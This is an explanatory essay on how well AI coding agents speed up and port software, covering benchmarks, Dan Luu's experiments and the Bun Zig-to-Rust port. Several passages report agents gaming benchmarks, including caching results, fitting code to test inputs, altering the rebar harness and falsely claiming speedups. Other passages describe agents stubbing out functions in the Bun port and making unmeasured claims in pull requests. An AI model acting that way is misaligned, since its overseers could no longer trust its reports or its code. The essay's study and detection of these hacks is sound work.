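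So programmers took shortcuts that saved their own time. In a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson give the example of a program that has to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no". Writing one from scratch takes work, so a developer might use a general speech recogniser and ignore every other word it detects. One such shortcut may waste little computing time. But if a program has twenty layers of them, each 80% as efficient as custom code, the whole program is about 87 times less efficient than it could be.

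This kind of waste is hard to remove by tuning. Fixing one of the twenty layers makes the program only 1.25 times faster, and profiling won't reveal one routine that causes most of the slowdown. Removing all twenty requires custom code throughout. For an old system, that is close to a rewrite with a new design, which is riskier than a port.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT white paper recommends U.S. focus on software performance engineering* reports that very few software engineers are proficient in performance engineering. The engineer Dan Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, thinks this is reasonable because there are many kinds of programming expertise and most employers have little use for this one. He finds the gap between the best user interfaces and the ones he can build just as absurd as the gap between how fast programs could be and how fast they are, and he has no plans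 to improve his interfaces.

Even specialists skip many improvements because verifying them costs too much. Luu, who has worked on processors and on the index behind Microsoft's Bing search engine, describes looking at many optimisations that would have made a program 2% faster but would have taken days to verify. He decided case by case whether to go ahead. Suppose an engineer costs $1,000 a day and needs ten days to write and check a change that cuts the computing bill by 2%. The change pays only if the bill over the program's remaining life exceeds $500,000, a threshold that very large companies easily pass. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* quotes Thompson as saying that small improvements bring Google and Amazon large financial returns because their data centres are so big. Other companies may have to invest a lot of engineering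 time before they learn whether there is any benefit.

### What changes if optimisation becomes cheap

Luu argued in 2026 that coding agents had removed most of this cost, and that they had begun to do so by November 2025. He estimates that they cut human time by a factor of a thousand to a million in many cases, because he can type a few sentences and leave the agent to write, test and measure the change. He estimates that they cut the money spent by a factor of about a thousand, based on the price of using the models and the cost of a specialist engineer at Bing. These are one engineer's estimates, from a post he wrote in a hurry as an experiment in publishing quick, non-rigorous results, and he expects it to contain some errors.

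If he is right about the cost, the $10,000 change now costs $10 and pays for itself on any program with a computing bill above $500. Many more optimisations would become worth making. Each would save less than $10,000, since those that save more were already worthwhile, but the savings could add up. If a program had room for a hundred independent changes that each made it 2% faster, together they would make it about seven times faster, though in practice many such changes overlap.

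The same fall in cost could make larger projects worthwhile. Luu quotes Michael Malis, who works on a database project called pgrust and thinks a lot of software would run faster with a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine instructions for a particular job while the program is running. Malis thinks few programs have one because they were too difficult to build. Luu also quotes Marc Brooker of Amazon, who expects software to fit one customer's workload instead of a whole class of workloads. Developers would then write code for each customer instead of reusing general code, which made sense only while custom code was expensive.

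Luu's measured gains are much smaller than these possibilities. He tried the idea on ripgrep, a program his coding agent constantly uses to search files for patterns of text. An agent changed ripgrep so that it starts each search normally while a second process translates the pattern into machine instructions, then switches to the faster version once it is ready. A few very simple searches became two to four times as fast. On representative searches that he had held back for testing, and where the method was supposed to help, the gain was about 7%. In a separate experiment, an agent tuned a pattern-matching engine to his past searches, which was then 2% faster than standard ripgrep on later ones. Each experiment took a few minutes of his time, and the agents were still making improvements when he wrote about the experiments.

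Someone also has to check that such gains are real. An agent had earlier spent a month building the engine that Luu used, guided by a public set of speed tests. The engine did well on those tests but was more than ten times slower than the best engines on tests the agent had not seen. After Luu told the agent that hidden tests existed, the engine improved to roughly the level of the second-best group. Luu thinks current models are poor at designing experiments, so a person has to set up the measurements. He adds that an agent told only to optimise will often make changes that are wrong. The owner of a payroll system would therefore have to check that it still calculates wages correctly, as well as measure its speed.

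### Where there is less to gain

The 7% gain is probably small because ripgrep was already fast. Specialists tend to optimize code that many people run, or that costs a lot to run, long before an agent works on it, as they did with Intel's matrix library. The most room for improvement is likely to remain in programs with few users or small budgets, where a large speedup saves less in total.

Gains will also vary widely between programs. In the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues predict that speedups will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will run into diminishing returns. In Schardl's version of their own example, the steps up to parallel loops made the program nearly 7,000 times faster, while the four more specialised steps that followed sped it up by a further factor of less than eight.

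Many programs also spend most of their time waiting for a network, a disk or a person. If the payroll system needs 5 milliseconds to calculate one worker's wages and 50 to fetch the worker's record from a database, making the calculation instantaneous would make the whole process only 1.1 times faster. If a manager then takes a day to approve the results, the time saved is negligible.

A change of design can sometimes shorten the wait. For example, the payroll system might request all the records at once. Luu once cut a page in a company's signup process from 50 megabytes to 5, and a test suggested that this raised revenue by about 0.5%. He also admits that a faster pattern matcher is arguably a silly way to speed up repeated searches of the same disk, since building an index would avoid reading most of the files. Changes like these can save far more time than better machine instructions,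 but whoever makes them has to understand what the program is for.

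## How AI agents compare with expert engineers at making code faster

One way to compare agents with engineers is to take a change an engineer made to speed up a real program, undo it, and ask an agent to make the code faster. Researchers can then time the agent's version and the engineer's on the same machine. The main benchmarks of this kind use popular Python libraries for data analysis and numerical work, and agents have mostly done much worse on them than the engineers.

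The design favours the engineers, though. Each task exists because someone found a speedup and the project accepted it, so the engineers are almost guaranteed to succeed. The comparison omits engineers' failed searches for improvements, as well as speedups an agent might find in code that no engineer has tried to tune.

### Repeating what an engineer has already done

GSO has 102 tasks from ten codebases, and about 60% of them require changes outside Python, often in faster languages such as C. The agent gets the codebase and a script that shows the slow operation. Its instructions, in Epoch AI's *GSO*, are to keep the program's behaviour the same and not to tune the code for the script's own inputs. An attempt succeeds if the program still works correctly and the agent achieves at least 95% of the engineer's speedup on hidden tests. For example, if the engineer made an operation ten times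 faster, the agent has to make it at least 9.5 times faster.

When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Late that year, GSO announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, which collects the official results, ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first at 44.1%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. It has no results for newer models, so the current best is probably higher.

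Some successes are not real optimisations. Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped to create GSO, found agents that stored the result of one call and returned it for the next, fitted their code to the test inputs, or deleted features. To detect such hacks, they gave GPT-5 the tests, the engineer's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, and took the majority verdict from several runs. By this measure, about 30% of all attempts were hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Most hacks are too crude to reach 95% of the engineer's speedup. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a hack rate of between 1% and 5% at that threshold. The GSO leaderboard now shows a score adjusted for hacks next to the unadjusted one. Stanford's description of its figures mentions no such adjustment, so those figures may be a few points too high.

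*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's speedup by the engineer's. Unlike a pass mark, this ratio shows how close the failures came. If the engineer made a task 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 0.24. A patch that breaks the library's tests counts as no speedup. The benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, and each of the 15 models had one attempt per task, with a three-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157.

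It would be natural to read 0.225 as "agents get about a quarter of the speedup that engineers get", but the score is a harmonic mean, which a few bad results can pull down a long way:

overall score = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose an agent matches the engineer on nine tasks out of ten. On the tenth, the engineer made the program 50 times faster and the agent submits a broken patch, which scores 1/50. The overall score is 10/(9 + 50), or 0.17, which is lower than Opus 4.5's. But the agents in the study matched the engineer on far fewer than nine tasks out of ten. Ma and colleagues report that even most of the correct patches were slower than the engineer's. They also found that where engineers had restructured the code, agents tended to make small edits for the particular input, which are harder to maintain.

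Agents did even worse in a test with stricter measurements. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) took 102 optimisations that engineers had made to three Python libraries, timed each on inputs of various sizes, and ignored any change in speed not clearly distinguishable from noise. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, and ran the first three as agents with up to 50 steps per task. The agents' patches passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of the tasks but measurably changed the running time on only 15% to 18%, compared with 93% for the engineers' changes. The engineers' changes also reduced peak memory use on 71% of the tasks, while the agents' patches almost never did.

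The average speedups in SWE-Opt are less informative than how often an agent finds a speedup, and on that measure Sonnet 4.6 was far behind the engineers. Sonnet's average speedup was 25.3 times, compared with 15.5 for the engineers, 1.29 for Gemini and 1.18 for GPT-5.2, but its average covers only the 15 or so tasks on which it had a measurable effect, and individual cases account for most of it. A few very large gains probably raise the engineers' average a lot too, since *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their median speedup on GSO is only 2.4 times. The agents were at a disadvantage because they never saw the speed tests and had to work out from a description which uses of the code to make faster.

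### How much better feedback recovers

Deng and colleagues found three reasons why agents fall short on GSO and SWE-fficiency. Agents often miss the bottleneck because they guess where the time goes, or measure only the Python part of a library that does most of its computation in C. They also stop early, typically at the first patch that passes the tests and is noticeably faster. Finally, they test too narrowly, so they can fail to notice when an ambitious change breaks something elsewhere in the library.

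PerfAgent is meant to fix these problems without changing the model. It runs an ordinary coding agent in a loop that starts with a profiler, a tool that records where a running program spends its time. The agent gets a short summary of the slowest parts of the code, including those written in C. After it submits a patch, the loop rebuilds the library, runs the tests that the changed code could affect, and runs the profiler again. The agent sees the results and tries again, for up to five attempts in total, and the loop keeps the fastest correct patch.

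In one task, the agent had to speed up a NumPy function that replaces text throughout an array. Its successive patches made the function 1.40, 2.36, 5.56, 5.87 and 5.85 times faster. The first two were shortcuts around the existing code. Profiling repeatedly showed that the function was spending time creating a separate object for each piece of text, and in the third patch the agent wrote a dedicated C routine that avoided this, as the human expert had done. An agent without this loop of profiling and patching stopped at its first shortcut.

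The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached 95% of the engineer's speedup, not counting hacks. The last column covers a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Set-up | GSO | SWE-fficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a standard scaffold | 19.6% | 26% |
| Loop with running times only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with running times and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Loop with running times and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
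| PerfAgent (running times, tests and profiler) | 39.2% | 74% |

The same model matched the engineers two to three times as often once it had better feedback and could not stop early. Extra computing doesn't explain this. When Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per GSO task and used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, it reached 26.5% and cost $11.01 per task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent. Explaining in the prompt how to use a profiler, then leaving the agent to use it unaided, didn't help on GSO either, with a score of 16.7%. GPT-5.1 could apparently write many of the engineers' optimisations but was poor at finding where they were needed.

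The 74% figure somewhat overstates the loop's ability. The SWE-fficiency tasks have no hidden speed tests, so the loop spends its five rounds improving performance on the same script that determines its score. GSO times the code on other inputs, and the loop still fails on three in five tasks there. It does worst on tasks where the engineer had changed low-level code, succeeding on 32% of them, compared with 50% of tasks that needed only Python.

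### How hard the humans had tried

Whether an agent beats human code depends heavily on how much effort people have put into that code. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KernelShift* using kernels, which here are small routines that each do one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. For 79 kernels, they had a plain version and one that experts had optimised for Arm processors. Agents started from the plain version and could compile, time or inspect their code up to 40 times in total. The table shows the speed of the best agent's code on each group of kernels, where 1 means as fast as the experts' code.

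| Source of the experts' code | Kernels | Best agent's relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a library for running neural networks on phones | 23 | 2.74 |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers | 26 | 1.95 |
| SIMD Loops, a collection of vectorised loops from Arm | 24 | 1.56 |
| KleidiAI, Arm's own hand-tuned kernels | 6 | 0.70 |

The ncnn result may overstate the agents' skill, because ncnn's experts had written for an older set of vector instructions and the agents could use a newer one. But the same pattern appears within llama.cpp. For one simple routine, the experts' version was only 1.3 times as fast as the plain code, and the typical agent's version was 6 times as fast as the experts'. For multiplying compressed matrices, the experts' code was 25 to 29 times as fast as the plain version, and the typical agent's code reached only 57% to 69% of the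 experts' speed.

These results fit Luu's searches, where the agents gained little because specialists had already tuned ripgrep. They also help explain why agents look so much better here than on GSO. A GSO task starts with code that engineers maintain and have often already tuned, and the agent must match a particular improvement that someone found worth making. In KernelShift, each task specifies the exact routine to work on, and in two of the four groups the agent's code is compared with general-purpose code that has to handle many cases.

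An agent also made code faster by fitting it to one use. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 matrix kernels in llama.cpp for the exact matrix sizes in two language models. The new kernels were about 1.5 times as fast as the originals on average. In the complete program, reading a prompt became 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and writing the answer only 1.04 to 1.10 times faster, in line with Amdahl's law. The comparison favors the agent because llama.cpp's developers could not have written a separate version for every model. But agents could make such versions practical if they can write them at low cost.

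Unfamiliar hardware still causes trouble for some agents. When the researchers moved from Arm's established vector instructions to a newer set for whole matrices, three of the five models lost more than half of their speed relative to the experts, while the two Claude models held steady. Many of the failing agents kept writing in the older style, perhaps because their training data contained few examples of the new one. An engineer would have few examples too, but Huang and colleagues note that human experts routinely inspect the machine instructions their code produces. The agents rarely did this, even though they had a tool for it.

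### Fixed problems with a time limit

The newest models do well when they have a working program, a precise definition of correct output and several hours. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 32 scientific programs from supercomputing competitions and gave each agent eight hours per program. The agent could time its work on a few public inputs any number of times. The researchers measured the final version on private inputs, many of which were larger than the public ones or different from them.

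Each agent's score is the average share of running time it removed, so making every program twice as fast would earn 50%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2%. A safety filter stopped Opus on three tasks, which counted as zero, and it scored 65.6% on the others. Sonnet made 23 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast. The 16 agents produced correct programs in 472 of 512 cases, which suggests that they now have less trouble keeping programs correct than making them faster. The results of *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own code, are similar. About 94% of the optimisation steps there gave correct output, and most of the steps that missed full credit did so because they were too slow.

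Accelerate Bench has no human reference, and people had tuned some of its starting programs better than others. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find large improvements, but not that it finds more than an expert would. Human references can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues, who re-ran the engineers' patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a similar benchmark on other machines and found that many tasks did not consistently meet the benchmarks' own rules for a valid speedup.

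Liu and colleagues also show why whole programs are harder to speed up than kernels. With no change to its code, the molecular simulator GROMACS ran at between 0.29 and 2.12 times its original speed, depending on how they built it and how many threads it used. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, delaying the loading of some large libraries gave a speedup of only 1.01 times, since the delay saves nothing if the program needs the libraries anyway. Combined with a second change, which sent more of the work to a simulator that didn't need those libraries, it gave a speedup of 6.4 times. An agent that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help may well discard the delayed loading.

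Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. By its figures, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. That person might get much further in a month, so the figures don't show that the model is thirteen times better. The possible speedup also depends on how slow the code was to start with. The plain C program for multiplying matrices left room for a speedup of more than 1,000 times, while a program that already used Intel's library would have left almost none. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, provided the models all started from the same code, because then the starting point affects both numbers equally.

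Luu describes a similar case, in which Jamie Brandon, an engineer preparing for job interviews, tried a performance test that Anthropic used to give to applicants and has since made public. He then had Claude continue from where he had stopped, and it got a much better result. Brandon said that he had thought of many of Claude's changes but had not got to them yet, and that he would have tried some of the others only if he had been working on the problem for weeks. Because Claude built on his work, the two results are not directly comparable. But the case shows that on a problem like this, the model has the advantage of being able to try every idea on the list, including those too tedious or unlikely for a person with a deadline. The engineers behind the GSO patches had no such deadline, and they could choose a problem they already understood.

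Luu thinks that Brandon "doesn't stand a chance" against a good model on a well-defined problem, but that agents have worse judgement than he does on open-ended problems. Luu's own month-long experiment best illustrates the second claim.

### A month of optimisation with little supervision

This experiment produced the pattern-matching (regex) engine that Luu later tuned to his own searches. According to *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and its target was rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of public speed tests. Luu told the agent not to tune the engine to those tests at the expense of other searches, but otherwise left it largely alone. After two weeks the engine roughly matched the regex library for the Rust language, which he considers the fastest general-purpose engine. Two weeks later the agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the Rust library.

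The tenfold slowdown on unseen tests appeared when Luu tried the engine on the tests for ripgrep, and it excludes searches that took so long he gave up waiting. Even after he told the agent about the hidden tests, the engine was 2.4 times slower than the Rust library overall, and about 4 times slower on the searches he thought mattered most.

The agent's lead on the public tests was also false. Luu had told the agent to run rebar in the standard way, but it had changed the interface so that its engine could take shortcuts. Run properly, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library. Luu let the agent optimise for a few more hours, and it claimed its engine was 1.28 times faster. In about a minute of checking, he found that for one pattern the engine reported the number of matches without looking at the text. With that and similar problems fixed, the engine was 1.4 times slower. After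 another night, the agent claimed its engine was 1.5 times faster, and Luu stopped there.

The engine is still remarkable, given that Luu says he knows almost nothing about the subject. When run properly, it was about twice as fast on the public tests as RE2, another well-known engine, and building one used to require rare expertise. But the agent's reports of its own success were repeatedly wrong, and a person had to find the errors. The measurements are as rough as those in Luu's other post, and he made little effort to prevent cheating, so the experiment is better evidence about unsupervised agents than about what a careful engineer could get from one.

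How running time is measured can determine whether an agent speeds up the program or just exploits the test. In an early version of the loop with running times only, Deng and colleagues averaged the times of many repeated runs. The agent appeared to match the engineers on 62 of the 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, but 18 of those patches were hacks, most of which saved something from one run to reuse in the next. After the researchers began timing only the first run, the number of hacks fell to 3.

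It is not always clear what counts as cheating. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), one agent studied how the benchmark checked its program, worked out what the inputs had in common, and wrote code to suit them. An engineer who knows exactly what data a program will process might reasonably do the same, as Luu's agent did when it tuned an engine to his past searches. *PERFOPT-Bench* suggests replacing the test data with equivalent data and seeing whether the speedup remains. For the payroll system, that could mean tuning the code on the January run and timing it on the February one. The speedup should remain if the optimisation relies on every worker having a contract, but not if it relies on there being exactly 412 workers.

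### Speedups that agents claim in real projects

Few projects test agents' speedups this carefully. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, searched 71,677 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub and identified 1,262 performance problems that the agents reported fixing. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test. One agent, Devin, reported cutting the time for a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours later, and nobody on the pull request's page mentioned repeating the measurement.

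The researchers re-ran some of the fixes themselves. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 23 that maintainers had rejected, only 6 delivered the claimed speedup. The result for rejected fixes is less reliable, because the researchers ran each one only three times and mostly on workloads that an agent had put together. Both samples are small and not random. For example, all 30 merged fixes included a change to a test.

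Maintainers do not seem to sort good fixes from bad ones very effectively. Projects had merged 57% of the fixes that were no longer open, and the outcome depended mainly on whether the project had accepted the agent's work before. The rate was 70% where the agent had a good record and between 31% and 37% otherwise. Qi and colleagues found no such link between merging and the kind of problem, the tests or the measurements in the pull request.

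They also found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed what the program does on inputs that no test covered. Some of these changes may be harmless, but in a payroll system one could miscalculate someone's overtime pay. Human engineers also make mistakes when optimising code. Selakovic and Pradel, whose 2016 study Qi and colleagues cite, looked at 98 optimisations that people had made to JavaScript programs and found that 16% slowed the program down on at least one JavaScript engine. That is lower than the 9 in 30 for agents, but the agents' figure also includes fixes that had no effect, so we can't conclude from this comparison that agents are less reliable than people.

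## How AI agents port a whole codebase

A port replaces the whole program, so a mistake anywhere can reach users, whereas an agent that speeds up one function can leave the rest of the program unchanged. The best-known port by AI agents is of Bun, a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language, in eleven days.

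Most of the details come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun and supervised the port. He has an interest in the port's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

He wanted the port because of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to write code to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. A program that releases memory too early may later read whatever has replaced the old contents, and crash. One that never releases it uses more and more memory, which is called a leak. Bun had many bugs of both kinds, partly because it has to combine manually managed memory with JavaScript, which manages memory automatically. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler adds the code that releases memory and rejects any program that could use the memory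 afterwards.

Sumner chose to translate everything at once and to keep the design. He had started Bun in 2021 in a similar way, translating part of another tool from Go to Zig by hand, line by line. The Rust was supposed to look like a mechanical translation, and the team would make it more natural later. A close translation would also keep the old bug fixes that Spolsky feared losing.

### From a porting guide to a merge

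Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how common patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One rule banned Rust's standard tools for files and networks, because Bun has its own. Another barred agents from using raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't check, just to get rid of an error. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data in Bun's data structures has to stay in memory, which the Rust compiler needs specified and the Zig code often left implicit.

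Sumner then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent, the writer, translated a file. Two reviewers looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fixer corrected them. All were instances of Claude, but the reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning. He thinks that a model, like a person, is biased towards getting its own code accepted. In one later case, the writer's code passed a piece of memory to a library, but Rust would have released the memory before the library finished with it. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

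The full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and spread the work over four copies, with sixteen agents in each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took about two days, by The Pragmatic Engineer's estimate, and none of the code worked at that point.

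The agents next had to get the code to compile. Bun had been a single unit in Zig, and Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 smaller units in Rust so that it would compile faster. After the agents resolved circular dependencies between the units, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed these in roughly twelve hours, partly while Sumner and his team slept.

Some agents, told to make everything compile, replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the work. Agents also wrote long comments to justify dubious workarounds. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions rather than repairing this code by hand. He told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had gone away. He spent most of the eleven days reading what the agents produced and changing the instructions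 when he saw a recurring mistake.

The first version that compiled crashed as soon as it started. Agents got the basic commands working, then ran the test files in batches of about 100 and fixed whatever failed. Two days after the first run on Bun's automated test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the full test suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that no tests were missing or skipped.

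### What the port cost

The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, although Willison (2026) remarks that people who work at Anthropic don't have to pay for it. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers who knew the codebase well about a year. Nobody has tested this guess, but it does not look obviously too high. Each engineer would have to translate about 15,000 lines a month, whereas COCOMO predicts at most about 300 lines a month for a new program of this size. Fifty times faster is a lot, even though translation should be much faster than writing a new program because someone has already made the design decisions.

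If the estimate is right, the port saved much more time than money. The Pragmatic Engineer compares the $165,000 to one engineer's base salary for a year at a mid-tier company. Three such engineers would cost about $495,000, three times as much as the model, and take 33 times as long.

The eleven days cover only the work up to the merge, though, and most users wait for a stable release. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Sumner and the Bun account announced for version 1.4, the first in Rust. The earliest was July 7, but the release came on August 20, 109 days after the port began. The team was also adding features during this time, and a port by hand would have needed a period of testing too. The $165,000 also covers only the work before the merge, so it excludes eleven later rounds of AI security review.

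Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand, because it would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. Agents therefore made a project worthwhile that had not been worth doing by hand, much as cheap agents do for Luu's small optimisations. The port did not save Anthropic three years of salaries, because Anthropic would not have paid engineers to do it.

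### What changed for users

By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the last Zig version. It was also somewhat faster and smaller. The port accounts for only part of these improvements, since the team made others before the release. The first two rows of the table come from Sumner's account of the port and the last two from the release announcement by Bun (2026).

| Measure | Zig version | Rust version | Main causes, according to the team |
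|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use after packaging one project 2,000 times | 6,745 MB | 609 MB | Better leak detection, helped by Rust's automatic release of memory |
| Requests per second on a simple web server | 169,600 | 177,700 | Optimisation across the Rust and C++ parts of Bun |
| Peak memory of an Express web server under load | 169 MB | 92 MB | Changes to how Bun allocates memory |
| Size of the program on Linux | 88.5 MB | 77.0 MB | The port, linker settings and the removal of unused data |

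Web servers and build tools ran 2% to 5% faster, but even this may not be due to Rust. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that Zig has supported the same kind of optimisation for as long as Bun has existed. Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he too has a stake in the matter. He also says the work to shrink the program had nothing to do with the rewrite, which is only partly right. By Sumner's figures, the first Rust version was already 6.8 MB smaller on Linux, although he attributes this largely to how his team had used Zig.

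A port that keeps the design makes the computer do nearly the same work in the same order, so it should bring only a small speedup. The large speedups in the matrix and option-pricing examples came from changing the order of the work or the layout of the data, which a port can also do. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) announced a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors, which his team had ported from typescript-go. On one large codebase, the port took 1.75 seconds, while the original took 12.58 seconds with its default settings and 5.88 seconds with more parallel work. These are Bun's own measurements, on a machine that could run 64 threads at once, but a gap this large presumably means that the port changed more than the language.

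### Mistakes that a million checks missed

Sumner's July account lists 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked a result, and computing that result also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed. The agents translated the line into a type of check that Rust's compiler deletes from release versions to save time, which also deleted the step that added the file. Everything worked in the developers' test builds, but live page updates broke for some users. To catch this bug, the reviewers needed to notice that two nearly identical lines did different things, the reverse of recognising the same algorithm in two different texts, which is what Yudkowsky wanted a codic sense to do.

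Another regression began when an agent set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a placeholder, and no one replaced it with the right number. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects went over the limit. The lower limit also exposed an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, because it made the bug easier to trigger. The bug was less dangerous in the port, where Rust stopped the program with an error, than in the Zig version, which on Linux or macOS would have written past the end of the list.

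Kelley asks why the test suite had missed all those bugs in the Zig code if it was good enough to catch the mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. For the port, the tests had to check that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than proving that Bun had no bugs. The Rust compiler could then rule out many of the memory bugs that the tests had missed. Kelley is still right that passing the tests was not enough, as the 19 regressions show.

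Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on whether agents count as reviewers. Two agents checked every translated line, and Sumner read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig. But if a person can carefully read 400 lines an hour, reading the million lines in the merge would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A full human review would have cancelled most of the time saved. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port, arguing that Sumner followed a real engineering procedure, with a guide, a trial, reviewers and tests, rather than relying on a prompt alone. This seems right, but a placeholder still got through.

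Some of the new code also lacks Rust's main protection. Programmers can mark code as unsafe, which lets it do things that the compiler can't check. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, most of them a single line that dealt with a C or C++ library. Piirainen thinks the number of these blocks suggests that the port did not deliver the safety that motivated it. A port that made the other 96% of the code safer would not be a failure, but the 4% may matter more than its size suggests. Many of Bun's old bugs arose where its own code met the JavaScript engine, which is still in C++, and much of the unsafe code is probably in the same place.

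### What happened after the merge

The outside evidence so far is limited but mostly favourable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since June 17. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which confirms that Anthropic was shipping the port to users.

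Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on its servers, had a more demanding use for Bun because it pauses idle programs and resumes them when a request arrives. After a pause, the Zig version still treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Prisma also had trouble with a memory leak, which it tested by running the same script on the Zig version and a preview of the Rust version. Prisma's Alexey Orlenko says, in a comment that Sumner quotes, that the Rust version handled these failures "perfectly".

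After the stable release, Bun fixed 202 issues in version 1.4.1 in September and another 166 in version 1.4.3 in October. These totals can include bugs that predate the port and faults in new features, so they are a poor measure of how many mistakes the port introduced.

Agents now seem to do most of the maintenance as well. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, and 15,800 commits (recorded changes) by Bun's bot in the month before the release, compared with 790 by Sumner. Sumner says he and his team find the new codebase very similar to the old one, because anyone who understood the Zig code can understand a mechanical translation of it. That familiarity will presumably fade as agents rewrite more of the code.

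### Why Bun was a favourable case

Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both versions unchanged. If the tests had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in the program and its test.

The agents also had a finished design to copy. When it was unclear what a function should do, an agent could look up the right answer in the Zig version. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that a port like this needs a highly motivated engineer who knows the codebase, and an owner who will spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work.

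On the day of the merge, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto commented that programming languages used to lock projects in, but that Bun could now probably move to any language in a week or two (quoted in Willison, 2026). This may be roughly true for a project with Bun's tests and budget, not counting the months between merge and release. Three other projects show what happens when some of these conditions are missing.

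### A compiler with no original to translate

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and no source code to translate, but they did have existing compiler test suites, and GCC, a widely used compiler, to compare results with.

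GCC became essential when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test. Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler only a random selection of files, which let each agent work on a different bug. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in that selection. If it failed, the agents could narrow down the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

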